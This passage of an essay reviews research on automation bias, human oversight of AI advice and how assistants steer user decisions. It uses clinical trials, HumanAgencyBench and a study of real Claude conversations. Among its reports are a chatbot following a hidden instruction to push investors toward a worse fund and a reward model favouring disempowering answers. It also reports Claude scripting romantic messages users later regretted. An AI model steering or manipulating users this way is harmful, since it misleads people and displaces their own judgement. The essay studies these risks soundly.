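Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested answering first under harder conditions. They asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own, while the other half answered first and could then change their answer. The researchers told everyone at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set it to be right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, then 50%, and finally none.

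The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering first didn't protect them. In the last block, physicians who had answered first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but they gave up many reasonable judgements after seeing the AI's answer.

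I wouldn't conclude from this that answering first does harm. The two groups did about equally well over the whole experiment. Their pattern of scores across blocks differed significantly, but the spread of scores in the last block is compatible with anything from a two-point advantage for answering first to a 27-point disadvantage. A large benefit in that block looks unlikely.

The study has other limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, although the physicians' experience made no difference to the results. The participants worked in a laboratory with no patient to examine. The blocks always came in the same order, and in the last one the picture of the heart sound came from a different recording than the audio. This mismatch was meant as an extra warning sign, but it makes it impossible to separate the effect of the AI's errors on the last result from the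 effect of the confusing display.

The physicians may have given up good answers because they relied on the AI's earlier record. Suppose a physician is 80% sure that a heart sound is normal, and an AI that has been right 96% of the time calls it abnormal. If their errors are independent, the odds that the AI is right are 1/4 × 24, or 6 to 1. Changing the answer is sensible if the AI is still that accurate, and nobody had told the physicians that it wasn't. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes. The physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the system.

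So they had a good reason to defer at first, but they kept deferring after it no longer applied. Answering first makes a person look at the case, but she may still not know that the adviser's record has changed.

Having people answer before they see the advice may still help when the adviser's record is stable. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before making their own judgement, especially if it came with an explanation. In the alien-medicine experiment, answering first helped hurried people who relied heavily on the advice.

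A hospital could also use the recorded first answers to detect a drop in the AI's accuracy, without relying on the vigilance of individual physicians. Suppose physicians are right 75% of the time on their own, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. They will disagree with a 90% accurate AI on 30% of the recordings. If its accuracy drops to 60%, they will disagree on 45%, and if it is always wrong, on 75%. A hospital that compared first answers with the AI's across all its physicians could notice a rise in disagreement within days. Schlicker and colleagues argue for monitoring of this general kind, because hospitals and developers see many more cases than one physician under time pressure.

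### Two separate judgements and a tie-breaker

An office can go further and never show the caseworker the recommendation. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose the *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and an AI system each decide the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides, also without AI advice.

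To see what this would do, let *h* be the share of files that a caseworker gets right alone and *a* the software's share. If all errors are independent and both caseworkers are equally good, the procedure is right with probability

*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The first term covers files that both get right at the start. In the other two, the caseworker and the software disagree, and the second caseworker picks the right side. With software that is right 92% of the time, this gives:

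| Caseworkers right alone | Right with the procedure | Files out of 60 that need a second caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 88% | 20 |
| 80% | 93% | 15 |
| 90% | 98% | 10 |

If caseworkers are right 70% of the time, the office would do better to follow the software. The procedure starts to beat this software when caseworkers are right about 77% of the time.

Berger and colleagues tested the idea on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions on questions such as skin cancer, fake videos and whether an offender would be rearrested. They combined people's unaided answers with the AI's and compared the results with people's decisions after seeing the AI's advice. The combined answers were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average, though by only 0.2 points in one. The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

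The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the person was wrong. People adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time, whereas an independent tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than people with advice. People kept a correct answer against wrong advice 80% of the time, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47% of cases, presumably because the same cases are hard for people and machines. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

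Nobody in these datasets worked under the procedure. The people whose answers served as tie-breakers didn't know the case was in dispute. In a real office, a senior caseworker who receives only disputed files would know that either a colleague or the software had got each one wrong, and she might start guessing which. The comparison also doesn't show how people behave after a year of working this way.

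The tick, the 92% and the software's reasons can't sway the caseworker, because she never sees them. No letter goes out unless at least one caseworker independently chose the outcome it states, so the software can't refuse a claim that both caseworkers would grant. But the arrangement amounts to a majority vote among two caseworkers and the software. When the caseworkers disagree, the software's answer decides the claim. Neither caseworker can overrule the result, and neither has seen the case for the other side. Berger and colleagues say that the method maintains human agency. That seems right for the staff as a group, but each caseworker has less power to decide a claim than she had before, and the office would have to work out whose name goes on the letter.

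### A traffic light beside the diagnosis

A less drastic remedy is to leave the recommendation on the screen and add a signal of how far to trust it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that they could consult or ignore. The researchers had deliberately put clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

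One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning, and the second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

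The trial calls this a nudge, but the light gives evidence about the particular case, much like a displayed confidence figure. If all three models share ChatGPT's mistake, though, the light is green just when the physician most needs a warning, and she has less reason to check the answer herself than she would without the light.

The result comes from a preprint and is fairly imprecise. Physicians saw the benchmark figure and the light together, so the trial can't show which helped. The 7.6 points also combine cases with right and wrong recommendations, and a physician could gain on the wrong ones while losing some of the benefit of the right ones. Half the recommendations were wrong, a far higher share than in most software a hospital would buy. According to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, the physicians had to have at least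 ten hours of training in using language models, so less prepared users might respond differently.

Giving people more information, even a list of alternatives, doesn't always protect them from following wrong advice. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with a language model's help. Step-by-step reasoning improved their diagnoses most. When the model instead presented a *differential diagnosis*, a list of conditions that might explain the findings, radiologists were more likely to follow wrong advice. Perhaps the list seemed to cover every possibility.

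### Fewer decisions, equal effort and no default

Several other remedies are supported more by argument than by experiment. One is to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. Users of Claude Code reject plans much more often than single commands, which fits the idea but doesn't establish it. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue for adding friction at strategic points in an agent's work, rotating its supervisors and training them to recognise fatigue. They draw on decades of research on automation but don't test these measures in their paper.

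Larger decisions also have a drawback that is easy to miss. If the caseworker approves a rule for 60 claims at once, she can think carefully about the policy, but she won't see the details of each person's case, such as a letter on page nine of one claim.

Another remedy is to require reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. This would remove the extra effort that an override form adds to disagreeing, but writing a 30-second reason on each of 60 files would take half an hour a day. The office could instead require the full form on six files chosen at random, whichever button she clicks. This would take 24 minutes, but the office would lose the written reasons for most overrides, and auditors may want them.

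People can give fluent reasons for choices they never made, so asking caseworkers why they agree should help more if they have to name the document that settles the claim. They must then open at least one document. An office that plants errors in its recommendations could test this by giving the new form to a random half of its caseworkers and comparing how well the two halves tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

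Plenty of evidence shows that neutral or absent defaults change what people choose, but much less shows that they improve those choices. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, people took a preselected basket 88% of the time, but chose the same kind of basket only 51% of the time when nothing was preselected. Removing the default evidently let people act more on their own views. However, a simple rule had picked the baskets, and accepting its choice could raise people's payoffs on average, so those who chose more independently may have earned less.

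I think an empty form is still the better starting point for the benefits office, because a pre-ticked box that repeats the written recommendation adds no information. An office that wants to keep the tick to save time should have to show that it doesn't make the person approving miss more errors.

### What developers promise about steering

When a person asks an AI assistant for advice in conversation, the assistant decides which options to mention, in what order, and how strongly to recommend each. There is no form to redesign, so the nearest thing to a design rule is the developer's published account of how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution.

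OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of the spec, says that models should help users "make their own best decisions" and avoid steering them with an agenda. It also says models should ask about the user's goals and give critical feedback, which goes beyond neutrality. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that the rules forbid steering by selective emphasis or omission. They also forbid companies that build on OpenAI's models to present an assistant as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda.

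In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

These are promises about conduct, and a model's actual behavior may not match them. The chatbot that talked investors into the worse fund ran on GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, and followed the researchers' secret instruction. A rule against having an agenda also can't remove an unintended bias, such as a model's tendency to favor whichever option it read last.

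### What assistants do when someone asks them to decide

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far assistants support a user's *agency*, which they define as the capacity to deliberately shape one's future through action. They tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour. For each kind, one language model wrote 500 simulated user messages, and another scored the answers out of ten, deducting points for specified faults.

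| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for the missing fact that matters most | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepting a user's unusual priority | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Correcting a false claim without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer away | 33.5% |
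| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to become, say, the user's partner | 33.0% |

In the tests of important decisions, the simulated user asked the model to make a decision, such as whether to quit a job, promised to act on the answer, and gave reasons why the model should choose, such as stress. The typical answer began with hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models scored 59.5% on these tests, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%.

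The developers' ranking depended on the behaviour being tested. In the tests of value manipulation, users had to choose between something odd they cared about, such as palindromes, and a conventional benefit, such as money. Anthropic's models had most often handed big decisions back to the user, but they were the worst of all the developers' at respecting the odd value, with a score of 25.1%. They were also the most inclined to correct the user's priorities, which shows that an assistant can refuse to choose for someone and still steer the choice.

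These results cover only the text of single answers. Sturgeon and colleagues didn't observe what real users did next, and the models are from 2025 or earlier. The marking also depends on contestable judgements. The model that marked the answers agreed moderately well with the average of several human raters (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and individual raters agreed less well with the other raters' average (0.32). Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against treating the scores as targets. The warning is wise because a model could score well on important decisions by never recommending anything.

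### Conversations that users rated highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using software that summarises conversations without revealing individual ones. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leads the user to hold false beliefs about the world, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

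They found severe potential in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, more often in personal matters such as relationships than in technical ones. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest. Claude wrote complete messages, including emojis, and said how many hours to wait before sending them. The users seemed to send them unchanged. Some later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

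This study counts deference as disempowerment only when it leads to distorted beliefs, borrowed values or actions that don't fit the person. That is close to the distinction between warranted deference and capture. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user valued beforehand or did afterwards. The rate may therefore be a poor guide to how many people were harmed.

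Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Similarly, in the meal study, the people who best resisted wrong advice tended to like the system less. This pattern matters more for assistants because developers train them partly on such ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores answers for training. Its developers had built it to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering one. Sharma and colleagues add that users' ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. In feedback data from late 2024 to late 2025, conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common, but a change in who gives feedback could explain that.

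### One answer, rewritten

Suppose a man asks an assistant what to do about his mother, who can no longer manage the stairs. He mentions a stairlift, turning the dining room into a bedroom, and moving her to a ground-floor flat. The assistant might reply:

> A stairlift is the best choice, and I'm 90% confident it's right for your mother. You could also convert the dining room, or move her, although moving is very stressful for older people. Shall I find some installers near you?

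The stairlift is listed first, possibly only because he mentioned it first. No track record supports the 90% figure. Moving is the only option presented with a drawback. The closing question makes the stairlift the default, because he can accept it with one word but has to start a new discussion to choose anything else.

Here is a version that justifies these features or drops them:

> I've ordered these by how easily you could undo them. A stairlift lets her keep her bedroom, but she has to be able to get on and off the seat safely. Converting the dining room means she won't need the stairs each day, but she would need a bathroom on that floor. Moving solves the problem for longest, but she would leave her home. If you do nothing for now, she keeps using the stairs. If she can use the seat safely and wants to stay, I'd start with the stairlift, because you can take it out again. If she can't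 use the seat safely, I'd rule out the stairlift. An occupational therapist could check this at the house, and I can't give you a meaningful percentage without knowing it. What does she want to do?

The answer still includes a recommendation, but it now gives a reason for the order of the options, and the man can reject that reason if cost matters more to him than reversibility. It lists a drawback for each option. It also names the real default, which is that his mother keeps using the stairs, and replaces the invented percentage with the fact the advice depends on.

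A developer could test such answers by the same criterion as the caseworker's screen. The advice should stay the same if the man lists his three options in reverse order, but change if he adds that his mother can't get up from a chair without help. The second version is longer, though, and may favour an option despite its neutral tone. Someone also had to choose to rank the options by reversibility, which favours the stairlift.

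### When neutrality makes the decision worse

People often want to be told what to do, and they may be right to want that. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that an experienced user who knows their question is vague may prefer a good guess to three clarifying questions. A user in distress may gain little from a balanced list of options.

The experiment with the meals gives a rough idea of how withholding advice affects accuracy. When the AI was right, people who saw its suggestion at once found the right ingredient about 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for people without AI. When it was wrong, the figures were 8% and 49%. If those rates held at other levels of reliability, showing the suggestion would lead to more right answers than hiding it unless the AI was wrong on more than about 44% of the meals. Only a very poor adviser would be wrong that often, so hiding a good one's suggestions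 to protect people's independence would mostly lead to more wrong answers.

The calculation works because every meal had a right answer. The man with three options for his mother faces a question that is only partly factual. On the factual parts, such as whether she can use the seat safely, the assistant should give him its best judgement as plainly as possible. But it has no record of being right about whether she would give up her home to be rid of the stairs. A single firm recommendation covering both invites him to trust the assistant's judgement on her preferences because of its authority on the facts.

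Even here, the right amount of choice depends on the situation. If he writes that she has just fallen and can't get up, the assistant should tell him in the first line to call an ambulance and offer no alternatives.
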